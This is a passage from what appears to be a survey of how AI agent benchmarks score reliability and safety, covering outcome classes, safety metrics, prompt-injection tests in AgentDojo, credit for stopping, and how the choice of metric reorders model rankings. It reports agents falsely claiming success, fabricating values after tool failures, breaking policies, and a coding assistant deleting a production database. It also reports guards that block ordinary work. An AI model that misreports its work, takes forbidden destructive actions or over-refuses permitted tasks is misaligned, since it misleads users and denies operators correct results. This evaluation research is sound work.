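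Burnell and colleagues made the general case for disaggregated reporting in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023). They asked researchers to break results down by the features of the problems and to publish the result for every test item, so that others can look for weaknesses the original researchers didn't consider. A benchmark can still report a composite, but it should calculate the composite last, from parts that anyone can download and weight differently. The Princeton tracker shows all the parts of its average, and each agent's page maps outcome consistency by task. If the tracker had also published the number of successes and runs for each task, readers could have found the error in the February formula from the data alone.

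## Scoring safe failures apart from harmful ones

The metrics in the earlier sections count every failed trial as 0, whatever the agent did, and the Princeton composite leaves safety out. But some failures do much more harm than others. Suppose an agent's refund tool returns a "service unavailable" error, so the agent tells the customer and passes the case to a person. That takes a few minutes of staff time.

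Microsoft's post on Thinkingbox describes a worse failure on its quiet-room task. The agent tells the hotel guest it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

Worse still, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this incident as a reason to measure safety. A failure rate counts each of these three cases as one failure, regardless of the harm it caused.

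### Five kinds of outcome

Each trial can go into one of five classes:

| Outcome | Task done? | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Yes | The agent broke no constraint |
| Success that broke a constraint | Yes | The agent broke a rule along the way |
| Safe failure | No | The agent broke no constraint, did no damage and did not claim success |
| False report of success | No | The agent broke no constraint and did no damage, but said the task was done |
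| Harmful failure | No | The agent broke a constraint or did damage, whatever it reported |

A delivery task in *OccuBench* shows why the second class is needed. An agent has to drive a parcel across Chicago and keep the vehicle's battery, which starts at 28%, above 15% at all times. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first and arrived with 82%. DeepSeek V3.2 set off at once and arrived with 12.5%, then recharged and handed over the right parcel. *OccuBench* scored this as a failure, the same as not delivering the parcel at all. A check of the final state alone would have passed it, since the parcel was in the right place and the battery was full. An operator could not learn from either score that the agent delivers parcels but risks stranding the vehicle.

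False reports include mistakes as well as fabrications. Kimi K2.5 extrapolated a wrong figure for the apartment building from incomplete records, and that figure would have misled a client as badly as the false confirmation misled the hotel guest.

Stopping isn't always safe either, so a benchmark has to check what the agent left half-finished before counting a stop as safe. In another *OccuBench* task, an agent had to hide the arrival countdown for one bus, clear maintenance holds on two buses and assign one of them as a replacement. Kimi K2.5 hid the countdown, then stopped after a single server error, which would have left passengers with neither a countdown nor a replacement bus.

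### How common are the hidden classes?

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found rule-breaking in 27% to 78% of the successes of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench. Across the retail and airline tasks, the models' ordinary pass^4 ranged from 18% to 58%. When only successes without rule-breaking counted, it ranged from 2% to 24%, and the ranking of the models changed.

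To count as a success in those figures, an agent had to pass all six checks, which covered its actions, its statements about the shop's policy and data, and whether it had answered every direct question. An agent that refunds the right amount but ignores a question about delivery times fails the last check, though few companies would consider that as serious as skipping an identity check.

One of the six checks compares what the agent said it did with the tool calls it made, so a benchmark can use it to find false reports like the hotel booking. Thinkingbox fails such trials because the record is wrong, but Microsoft's published breakdown sorts failed trials by cause and doesn't count false reports separately. On average, 77.5% of failed trials involved a tool error or unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. In 12.1%, the agent made a change but got the record, value or policy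 wrong, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change. A trial in the largest group could have ended with either an apology or a false confirmation.

False reports depend heavily on whether the agent can see that a tool has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a failure, agents stated a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool returned an explicit failure message, the agents reported the failure honestly. The rate fell about tenfold when one sentence naming a failure state was added to the prompt. So a benchmark's false-report rate depends partly on its error messages and prompts, and comparing agents is fair only if these are the same.

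### Frequency times severity

Rabanser and colleagues use two safety metrics, both from 0 to 1 with higher scores better. *Compliance* is the share of trials in which the agent broke no constraint. *Harm severity* covers only the trials with a violation. Each gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25, 0.5 or 1), and the metric is 1 minus the average weight. The safety score combines the two:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{safety}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

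The first bracket is how often violations happen and the second is how bad they are on average.

Suppose an agent breaks a constraint in five of 100 trials, and the five violations have weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Compliance is 0.95. The average weight is 2.25/5 = 0.45, so harm severity is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The safety score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.9775.

Harm severity can mislead when reported alone. If developers fix the four lesser violations but not the worst one, harm severity drops from 0.55 to 0, even though the agent is safer. The combined score correctly rises to 0.99.

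But the combined score can be the same for agents whose failures differ greatly in severity. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of trials scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, and one that commits the mildest kind in 4% of trials also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. These weights make one violation of the worst kind, such as losing a database, equal to four minor ones, which hardly any company would accept.

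The scale is even flatter than the three weights suggest. GPT-4o judges each error on a scale from 0 to 10, with labels and examples in its prompt, and the researchers then convert the scores to weights:

| Judge's score | Label in the prompt | Examples in the prompt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 | Low | Wrong output, recoverable problems | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium | Repeated failures, exhausted resources | 0.25 |
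| 6–8 | High | Exposed personal data, security problems | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical | Destructive operations, data loss | 1 |

An error that the judge rates "high", such as exposing a customer's personal data, gets the middle weight and counts only twice as much as a wrong output.

The arithmetic supports Rabanser and colleagues' decision to keep rare, severe harms out of an average. If safety were a fourth dimension with equal weight, an agent that did catastrophic damage in 1% of trials would lose only 0.0025 points, which disappears when the score is rounded to two decimals. They prefer to treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't offset any decline in it. By the same argument, the limit should apply to the number of violations at each level of severity rather than to the safety score, which is also an average.

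Their τ-bench results do separate violations by severity and type. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The other types were making unauthorized changes, accessing an account without a proper identity check, and bending the rules under pressure from customers. The newest models broke constraints much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wrong amounts to the difficulty of exact arithmetic. If they are right, a company could prevent many of these errors by having ordinary software calculate the refund.

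### Completion under policy

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, take a stricter approach, in which a completed task counts only if the agent broke no policy. The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business web applications and 3,057 policies, such as asking before deleting a customer's record. If $C_t$ is 1 when the agent completes task $t$ and $V_t$ is the number of violations, then over $T$ tasks

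$$\text{completion under policy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\times\mathbb{1}[V_t=0]$$

where the last factor is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested three agents, all built on GPT-4o and now long out of date:

| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% | 41% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 42% |
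| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% |

WebVoyager lost the smallest share, but Levy and colleagues explain that it seldom got far enough for the policies to apply. Retention ratios also favor weak models in this way. Average completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more.

These scores count a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. That is too lenient for safety, because an agent that deletes a record without asking on its first attempt can still get full credit by succeeding on its second. When all three attempts had to succeed within policy, the scores were 5.0%, 3.0% and 2.0%.

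An agent can't raise its completion under policy by refusing to work, because an unfinished task scores 0. But safe failures, false reports and deleted databases all score 0 too. *ST-WebAgentBench* therefore adds a *risk ratio* for each type of policy, which is the number of violations divided by the number of policies of that type. The published ratios are hard to interpret. Agent Workflow Memory broke consent policies 37 times, and the benchmark has 322 of them, so the ratio would be 11%, but the paper reports 0.44%.

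### Separate scores for work and attacks

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, don't combine usefulness and safety at all. They test agents against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a task with an attacker's goal. It reports three numbers:

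- *benign utility*, the share of tasks solved when there is no attack
- *utility under attack*, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects
- *attack success rate*, the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met

The last two don't have to add up to 100%. If an agent solves 50% of the cases cleanly and the attacker succeeds in 20%, in the other 30% the attacker failed but the agent didn't properly complete the user's task.

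In 2024, no model solved more than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks against the best agents succeeded in under 25% of cases. Most models' utility fell by 10 to 25 points under attack. More capable models tended to have higher attack success rates, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is too weak to complete the attack.

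It can also be a sign of an overcautious defense. *CT0* (2026) ran AgentDojo tasks with guards that try to block such attacks:

| Guard | Successful attacks, of 64 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 23 |
| S1 | 4 | 13 |
| S2 | 2 | 22 |

Both guards greatly improved the agent's results under attack, but S1 also stopped it from doing almost half of its ordinary work, while S2 stopped it from doing one task. With three separate numbers, a bank and a travel agency can make different choices from the same results, but someone still has to decide how many lost tasks a prevented attack is worth.

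### Credit for stopping

If a fault is permanent and the agent has no other way to complete the task, it should stop and report the fault. Most benchmarks give no credit for this, but two from 2026 do.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a failed tool, that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. *Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$, whatever the task, gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

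Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Liu and colleagues found that skill at deciding when to stop was largely independent of skill at the tasks. Some agents stopped too late. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they canceled first, found no suitable seat and told the customer that the rebooking had failed. The message was true, but the customer no longer had a flight. A grader that read only the message could count this as a correct refusal, so the benchmark also checks the log for irreversible actions.

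*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents with faults they couldn't fix. The agents gathered enough evidence to identify the fault in 98.6% of runs, taking seven or eight steps on average among the runs compared, but they generally kept going. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person helped, but it also led to some unnecessary handoffs when the fault was temporary and would have cleared after two failed calls. The model Terra's success rate on these temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. An evaluation with only permanent faults would not have shown this drop.

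Tasks in which the agent should stop have a different correct outcome from the original tasks, so they are not perturbations in the usual sense. Their results belong in a separate column, because averaging them into a retention ratio would mix two different skills.

### What each outcome costs

An operator who can put rough prices on the five outcomes can decide whether an agent that stops more often is better. In this invented example, a cost of 1 is what it takes for a member of staff to do the task by hand. Agent E rarely gives up, agent F often does, and the last column is a program that hands every task to a person:

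| Outcome | Cost each | Agent E | Agent F | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 86 | 65 | 0 |
| Success that broke a constraint | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe failure | 1 | 4 | 32 | 100 |
| False report of success | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful failure | 50 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total cost per 100 tasks** | | **125** | **87** | **100** |

Agent E completes 89% of tasks and agent F completes 66%, but F is cheaper. E costs more than having no agent, because its two harmful failures cost more than the rest of its work saves.

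The ranking depends on the penalty $h$ for a harmful failure. The totals are 25 + 2$h$ for E, 37 + $h$ for F and 100 for the program that always stops. E is best when $h$ is below 12, as it might be for an agent that drafts emails for someone to check. F is best when $h$ is between 12 and 63. Above 63, the program that always stops has the lowest total, so the company is better off doing the work by hand.

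The program that always stops would do very well under poorly designed scoring rules. It has perfect compliance and an attack success rate of zero. If a benchmark gave one point for every success and every safe failure, the program would score 100, F would score 97 and E would score 90. The share of failures that are safe is also a poor target, because an agent could raise it by giving up on tasks it can complete. That share is 36% for E, 94% for F and 100% for the program.

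There are two ways to close this loophole. Liu and colleagues give credit for stopping only on tasks where stopping is right, and only if the agent also completes the matching task. The cost table assigns a cost to every handoff, so an agent that always stops costs as much as having no agent. The table requires costs that a benchmark's designers can't know for every operator, but if they publish the counts in the five classes, each operator can fill in its own costs.

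### When the judge is wrong

A program can easily check some outcomes, such as whether a record still exists, but a person or a language model usually has to read the transcript to check others, such as whether an agent misstated a policy. Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on a language-model judge as a limitation and leave human validation to future work.

When harm is rare, even a good judge can raise more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose an agent breaks a constraint in 1% of trials, and the judge catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 2% of the clean trials. The judge then flags 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88% of all trials, and more than two thirds of those flags are false. An agent with no violations would appear to have a violation rate of 2%.

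If people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, the true rate can be estimated. With $q$ as the share of trials flagged, $s$ as the share of real violations that the judge catches and $f$ as the share of clean trials that it flags,

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

which here is (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. The sample has to include trials that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged. Cao and colleagues analyzed 131 of the flagged successes by hand, but a review of flagged trials can't reveal violations that the judge missed. GPT-5 was also both the judge and one of the three agents, so its own results need the most careful checking.

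*AgentDojo* avoids language-model judges because text that hijacks the agent could also hijack the model that grades it. Instead, it uses programs to check each attack's effect on the simulated applications. Programs also make mistakes. For example, *ST-WebAgentBench* checks whether an agent asked for consent by comparing its message with a set template, so it could record a violation when the agent did ask but used very different words.

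### How many trials a rare harm needs

A single trial can decide whether E or F scores better. If one of F's 32 safe failures had been harmful, F's total cost would have been 136, more than E's. With so few trials, a difference of one harmful failure could easily be due to chance. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% requires about 2,300 trials of each agent.

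Seeing no harm at all also proves little in a small test. If $n$ independent trials contain no harmful failure, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence:

| Trials without a harmful failure | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row uses the size of the Princeton protocol on τ-bench, which runs 26 tasks five times each. The last row gives the number of trials needed to show a dangerous failure probability below one in 100,000, the level that Rabanser and colleagues cite from the strictest class of an industrial safety standard. Thinkingbox's 10,140 trials per model could in principle rule out rates above 0.03%, but they are 20 repeats of 507 tasks, and repeating a task in which the agent has no chance to do damage adds no information about harm.

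With a limited budget, testers can find more harmful failures by choosing tasks in which harm is likely, such as deleting records, issuing refunds with confusing amounts, or making payments with tools that fail halfway through. A few hundred such trials can expose weaknesses that thousands of routine ones would miss. The resulting harm rate applies only to those situations, so an operator has to multiply it by how often they arise to estimate how much harm they would cause in real work.

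## How the choice of metric changes model rankings

A leaderboard's order depends on the metric, even when every metric is computed from the same trials. This matters because buyers looking for the best model mostly read the order and skip the scores. Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of all model pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tied pairs count toward neither share. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 when the two shares are equal.

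### OccuBench: from ninth to second

These are the ranks of the nine models that *OccuBench* tested with failing tools:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst condition | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 4 (tie) | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 4 (tie) | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
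| GLM-5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Nine models form 36 pairs. The clean order and the order by worst condition agree on 31 pairs, disagree on 4 and have one tie, so their correlation is (31 − 4)/36 = 0.75. The clean order and the order by ratio agree on 22 pairs and disagree on 14, so their correlation is only 0.22. Two unrelated orders of nine models would often have a correlation at least that far from zero by chance, so a model's clean rank is almost useless for predicting its rank by ratio.

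MiniMax M2.7 ranks ninth on clean tasks, seventh by score in the worst condition, and second by ratio. Of the 14 model pairs whose order the ratio reverses, 12 involve MiniMax or GLM-5, the two models with the lowest clean scores.

### AgentNoiseBench: three models in first place

In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues tested 11 models with thinking turned on. These are the five with the highest τ²-bench scores under tool noise:

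| Model | Clean | With tool noise | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | **87%** | 56% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | **61%** | 0.75 |
| GLM-4.6 | 75% | 56% | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73% | 57% | 0.78 |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | **0.81** |

Qwen3-Max, GPT-5.2 or o3 can rank first depending on the metric, so Alibaba and OpenAI could each accurately advertise a model as the best. GPT-5.2 is the best choice for a company whose tools often return bad data. Qwen3-Max falls to a tie for fourth place with noisy tools and to eighth of 11 by ratio. Ratios can therefore lower the strongest model's rank, as well as raise the ranks of weak models as they did on *OccuBench*.

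### The Princeton tracker: accurate agents with ordinary consistency

The robustness and consistency scores in the Princeton reliability profile give an agent no direct credit for solving more tasks. Four of the 15 agents in Princeton University's June 2026 data, averaged over τ-bench and GAIA, rank as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by robustness | Rank by consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
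| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 2 | 7 (tie) | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 5 | 3 | 11 (tie) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 7 | 11 (tie) | 8 (tie) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 15 | 11 (tie) | 11 (tie) |

GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku have the same consistency score, 0.72, although GPT-5.5 solves more than four times as many tasks. GPT-5.5's score is also an average of two very different results, 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. An airline and a research firm would therefore need different rankings, even if both cared only about consistency.

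The robustness ranking is fragile because the scores are close together. Twelve of the 15 agents score between 0.92 and 0.99, and GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are eight places apart but differ by only 0.04. On τ-bench alone, Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.979. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.922 for GPT-5.2, which solves about three times as many tasks as Claude 3 Haiku.

Low accuracy doesn't guarantee a high robustness rank, though. In Princeton University's earlier τ-bench table of 13 agents, an agent with 44.6% accuracy came second on robustness. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 42.3% accuracy, came last with a robustness score of 0.85, as Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows. With only 26 tasks, luck could explain part of that gap.

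### Why ratios reorder models

Across the four benchmarks, metrics that count successes under stress stay fairly close to the clean order, and the other metrics mostly don't:

| Benchmark | Metric | Correlation with clean order |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, 18 models | pass^20 | 0.82 |
| OccuBench, 9 models | Success in the worst condition | 0.75 |
| AgentNoiseBench, 11 models | Success with tool noise | 0.71 |
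| AgentNoiseBench, 11 models | Retention ratio | 0.40 |
| Princeton, 15 agents | Consistency | 0.38 |
| Princeton, 15 agents | Robustness | 0.36 |
| OccuBench, 9 models | Retention ratio | 0.22 |

Success under faults equals clean accuracy multiplied by the retention ratio, so a model with higher clean accuracy has an advantage on this metric. A less accurate model ranks above it only if its retention ratio is higher by a larger factor than its clean accuracy is lower.

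On *OccuBench*, Kimi K2.5's clean score is 1.19 times MiniMax's, but MiniMax's retention ratio (its score when tools fail divided by its clean score) is 1.39 times Kimi's, so MiniMax scores higher than Kimi when tools fail. GPT-5.2's clean score is 1.48 times MiniMax's, and MiniMax's retention ratio is only 1.03 times GPT-5.2's, so GPT-5.2 still scores far higher than MiniMax when tools fail. Ranking by retention ratio puts MiniMax slightly above GPT-5.2 because the ratio divides out the clean score, which accounts for GPT-5.2's whole advantage. Effective robustness also removes that advantage.

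### When repeated trials reverse an order

Pass^k doesn't divide by clean accuracy, but it can still reverse an order, as it does with agents A and B. For two trials, an exact formula shows why. If $m$ is an agent's average success rate and $v$ is the variance of its success rates across tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^2 = m^2 + v$$

A scores 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, and B scores 0.42 + 0 = 0.42. B gains 0.06 from its higher average, but A gains 0.24 from its concentration on certain tasks, so A ranks higher.

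A less accurate agent A can overtake B at a higher k only if A is more likely than B to succeed on at least some tasks. As k grows, tasks that an agent usually solves but sometimes fails count for less, until only the tasks it never fails matter.

Both kinds of agent appear on Thinkingbox, where Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. Ranking the models by pass^20 instead of single-trial success reverses the order of only 12 of the 153 pairs of models, and nine of those pairs include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra rises from fifth to second, and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 13th to seventh despite a single-trial success rate of only 32.1%.

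Opus 4.6 behaves much like agent A. Of the 507 tasks, it solved 70 in all 20 trials and 222 in none, so its result never varied on 58% of the tasks. Qwen3.6-27B has almost the same average, 32.9%, but solved only 12 tasks every time.

The published ranking uses the estimator $(c/n)^{20}$. With the unbiased estimator, Opus 4.6 would rank sixth, because it also overtakes Kimi-K3, 70 tasks to 68.

The rankings differ more between the two metrics that use all 20 trials, pass^20 and pass@20, with a correlation of only 0.56. Claude Opus 5 is first by pass^20 and ninth by pass@20, while Kimi-K3 is sixth by pass^20 and first by pass@20. Averaging the two metrics would produce a ranking that suits neither an operator who needs every attempt to work nor one who can keep the best of several.

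### Short tasks and long ones

Khanal and colleagues report that ranking models by capability and by reliability gives substantially different orders. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The capability ranking is based on success on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, and the reliability ranking on success on tasks that take two hours or more.

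Both rankings use the success rate on a single attempt, so "reliability" here means succeeding on longer tasks, not succeeding repeatedly on the same task. The result therefore can't be compared with a change from pass^1 to pass^20.

The paper's main example of a change in rank is GLM-4.5 Air, which is first on short tasks with 94.9% but fourth on the longest with 66.7%. Mistral 24B rises from eighth to fifth. The correlation between the short-task and longest-task rankings is 0.58. The paper also describes Llama 3.3 70B as climbing from fifth to third or fourth, but the paper's scores put it seventh on short tasks and sixth on the longest.

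GLM's fall from first place is less dramatic than it looks, because its lead on short tasks was only one point and its 95% confidence interval extends four points either way. The paper also prints a second set of success rates, which it says used the same scaffold and number of trials. In that set, GLM scores 91% on short tasks and 69% on the longest, ranking fourth on both, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.80. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets differ.

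In the first set, eight pairs of models switch order, but in all eight the gap on short tasks is too small to establish which model was ahead to begin with. The more useful finding is that models with similar scores on short tasks can differ widely on long ones, so a company with long tasks would learn very little from a test on short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and Llama 3.3 70B on 74.7%, but on the longest tasks they succeeded on 34.3% and 54.5%.

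### Which reversals exceed the noise

A change of metric truly reverses the ranking of two models only if one is better by the first metric and the other is better by the second. Either gap could be due to chance, and it is easy to make the mistake of checking only the more striking one.

Even in Thinkingbox, which has the most trials, only four of the 12 pairs of models that change order between k = 1 and k = 20 differ by more than two standard errors at both values. In one of the four, GPT-6 Astra trails GPT-5.4 by 7.1 points on single trials (standard error 2.6) but leads by 16.3 points on pass^20 (standard error 3.0). In the other three, Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also change places, but the gaps between them at both values of k are small enough to be chance.

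On *OccuBench*, four pairs of models swap order between clean tasks and the worst condition, but only one of these reversals comes close to that standard. Kimi K2.5 leads MiniMax by 10.2 points on clean tasks (standard error 3.5) but trails it by 6.8 points in the worst condition (standard error 3.6).

Even this case is uncertain, because the ranking also depends on the simulator. *OccuBench* reran eight models with Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator, and that change alone reversed the order of four pairs. Adding faults reversed only two pairs among these models, Kimi with MiniMax and Kimi with GLM-5, and both were among the four. The choice of simulator therefore affected the order of these eight models more than tool faults did.

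The large gaps on AgentNoiseBench are more reliable. Scores typically varied by one to four points between runs, which is far too little to explain the difference between o3's ratio of 0.81 and Qwen3-Max's 0.64. o3's lead over Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.78) is only about two standard errors, and those errors account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. The claim that o3 keeps more of its score than Qwen3-Max is therefore sound, but the claim that o3 is the most robust of the 11 models is weaker.

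### Does a robustness ranking predict results on new tasks?

A ranking is useful to a buyer only if it also holds for the buyer's own tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes judging rankings by *predictive validity*, the correlation between agents' order on the tested tasks and their order on new ones.

The position paper by Patel and colleagues reports no new experiments. Its most direct evidence comes from a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The organizers scored entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. For 20 entries in the planning track, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation (a rank correlation from −1 to 1) of 0.69. For 13 entries in the execution track, it was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, so Patel and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

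The competition shows that a public ranking can fail to predict the hidden one. Both rankings used ordinary scores, so the competition didn't test robustness metrics. It is unknown whether a ranking adjusted for robustness would have predicted the hidden results any better.

What the paper proposes is a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c)=\alpha\,\bar{Y}_c-\beta\,\sigma_c-\gamma\,\text{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's mean score on the tested tasks, and $\sigma_c$ measures how much its rank changes across three kinds of new task: held-out tasks from the same benchmark, tasks on other equipment (hydraulic pumps instead of chillers, for example), and reworded tasks. $\text{IQR}_c$ is the interquartile range (25th to 75th percentile) of its scores on individual tasks. Nobody has yet fitted the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

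The last term looks like a mistake for anyone who needs repeatable work. Agent A's interquartile range is 1 and agent B's is 0, so the formula penalizes A for the same concentration that pass^k rewards. If $\gamma$ were more than 0.6$\alpha$, an agent that failed every task but had an equally stable rank would outrank A.

Patel and colleagues deserve credit for stating in advance what would refute their position. Their conditions include that the correlation between old and new rankings falls below 0.85 on at least two of the three kinds of new task, and that a top-three agent drops out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits. They commit to publishing the position as refuted if the conditions are not met.

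The 0.85 threshold needs a control, however, because noise alone can push a correlation below it. Two random halves of a small benchmark may rank agents differently even though their tasks are of the same kind. A low correlation would be evidence that the ranking fails to transfer only if it were lower than the correlation between such halves.

Thinkingbox, by Li and colleagues, gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks can affect model rankings. It reports scores by domain for 14 models that did not receive the paper's own extra training. Between the retail and hotel-booking tasks, 16 of the 91 model pairs change order (Kendall correlation 0.65). Going from one trial to pass^20 on the full benchmark reverses seven of the same pairs. Some of the 16 changes are noise, since each domain has only about 100 tasks, but a hotel would do well to test models on booking tasks before considering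 how many trials, k, to use.

AgentNoiseBench's published scores allow a small direct test of robustness rankings. It tested the same models on τ²-bench and VitaBench, so one can rank them on τ²-bench in three ways and see which order best matches their order on VitaBench with noisy tools:

| Order on τ²-bench | 11 models with thinking | 14 models without |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.31 | 0.45 |
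| Success with tool noise | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Retention ratio | 0.84 | 0.29 |

The ratio predicts the new order very well with thinking turned on, but it is the worst predictor of the three with thinking off. Anyone who had looked at only one group would have drawn a confident and probably wrong conclusion about ratios.

The plain success rate with noise was a better predictor than clean accuracy in both groups. It also predicted the *clean* VitaBench order slightly better for models without thinking (0.40 against 0.38) and clearly better for models with thinking (0.73 against 0.51). The groups are small, several models appear in both, and the same method generated the noise on both benchmarks, so these differences could be partly luck. For now, a buyer who expects unreliable tools has more reason to rank models by how many tasks they complete under noise than by the share of their clean score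 that they keep.

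## What existing checklists and standards ask for

Readers need the results of individual trials to recompute a ranking under another metric. Benchmark papers seldom publish them, and many don't even report how much a score could vary by chance.

### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially revised benchmarks for language models, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, the newest from 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts chose and coded the final set.

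That figure is approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, the two sets of answers had an average kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The figure also covers language-model benchmarks of every kind, so it isn't an estimate for agent papers in 2026.

Bjarnason and colleagues write that papers on agents too rarely state how many runs a score is based on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked at disclosure more broadly in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The two reports used different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

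They then scored eight agent benchmark papers and four papers on older static tests, such as HumanEval. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described five things: the benchmark version, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. (τ-bench, whose designers did publish costs, was not in the sample.)

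A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass, and some of the scores were judgment calls. SWE-bench got 0 for its scaffold because its designers tested models without one, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi concede that another auditor might have marked the field "not applicable". The gap between 0.38 and 0.66 is therefore less certain than the finding on cost, which required little judgment.

Some conferences make authors answer questions about statistics. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist, according to the copy reproduced in *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026). One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, and authors may answer "no". *Automating ML for Science* (2026) answers no because its main experiments ran each agent once per task, and each run was long. It does give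 the mean and standard deviation of four runs on six benchmarks, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a leaderboard.

A "yes" wouldn't tell readers much about consistency either, because researchers can calculate a valid error bar from one run of each task. The spread of results across tasks already includes the agent's randomness. If agents A and B each solve six of ten tasks in a single run, both score 60% with a standard error of about 15 points, even if A would solve the same six tasks in a second run and B probably wouldn't.

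The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the gap between them. If identical runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points and the true gap is $\Delta$ points, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each agent on the whole benchmark. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a 2-point gap takes nine runs.

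Other work needs far more. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) does this calculation for methods that automatically improve an agent's scaffold, using the gaps that nine papers reported between such methods. These are the independent runs needed per method:

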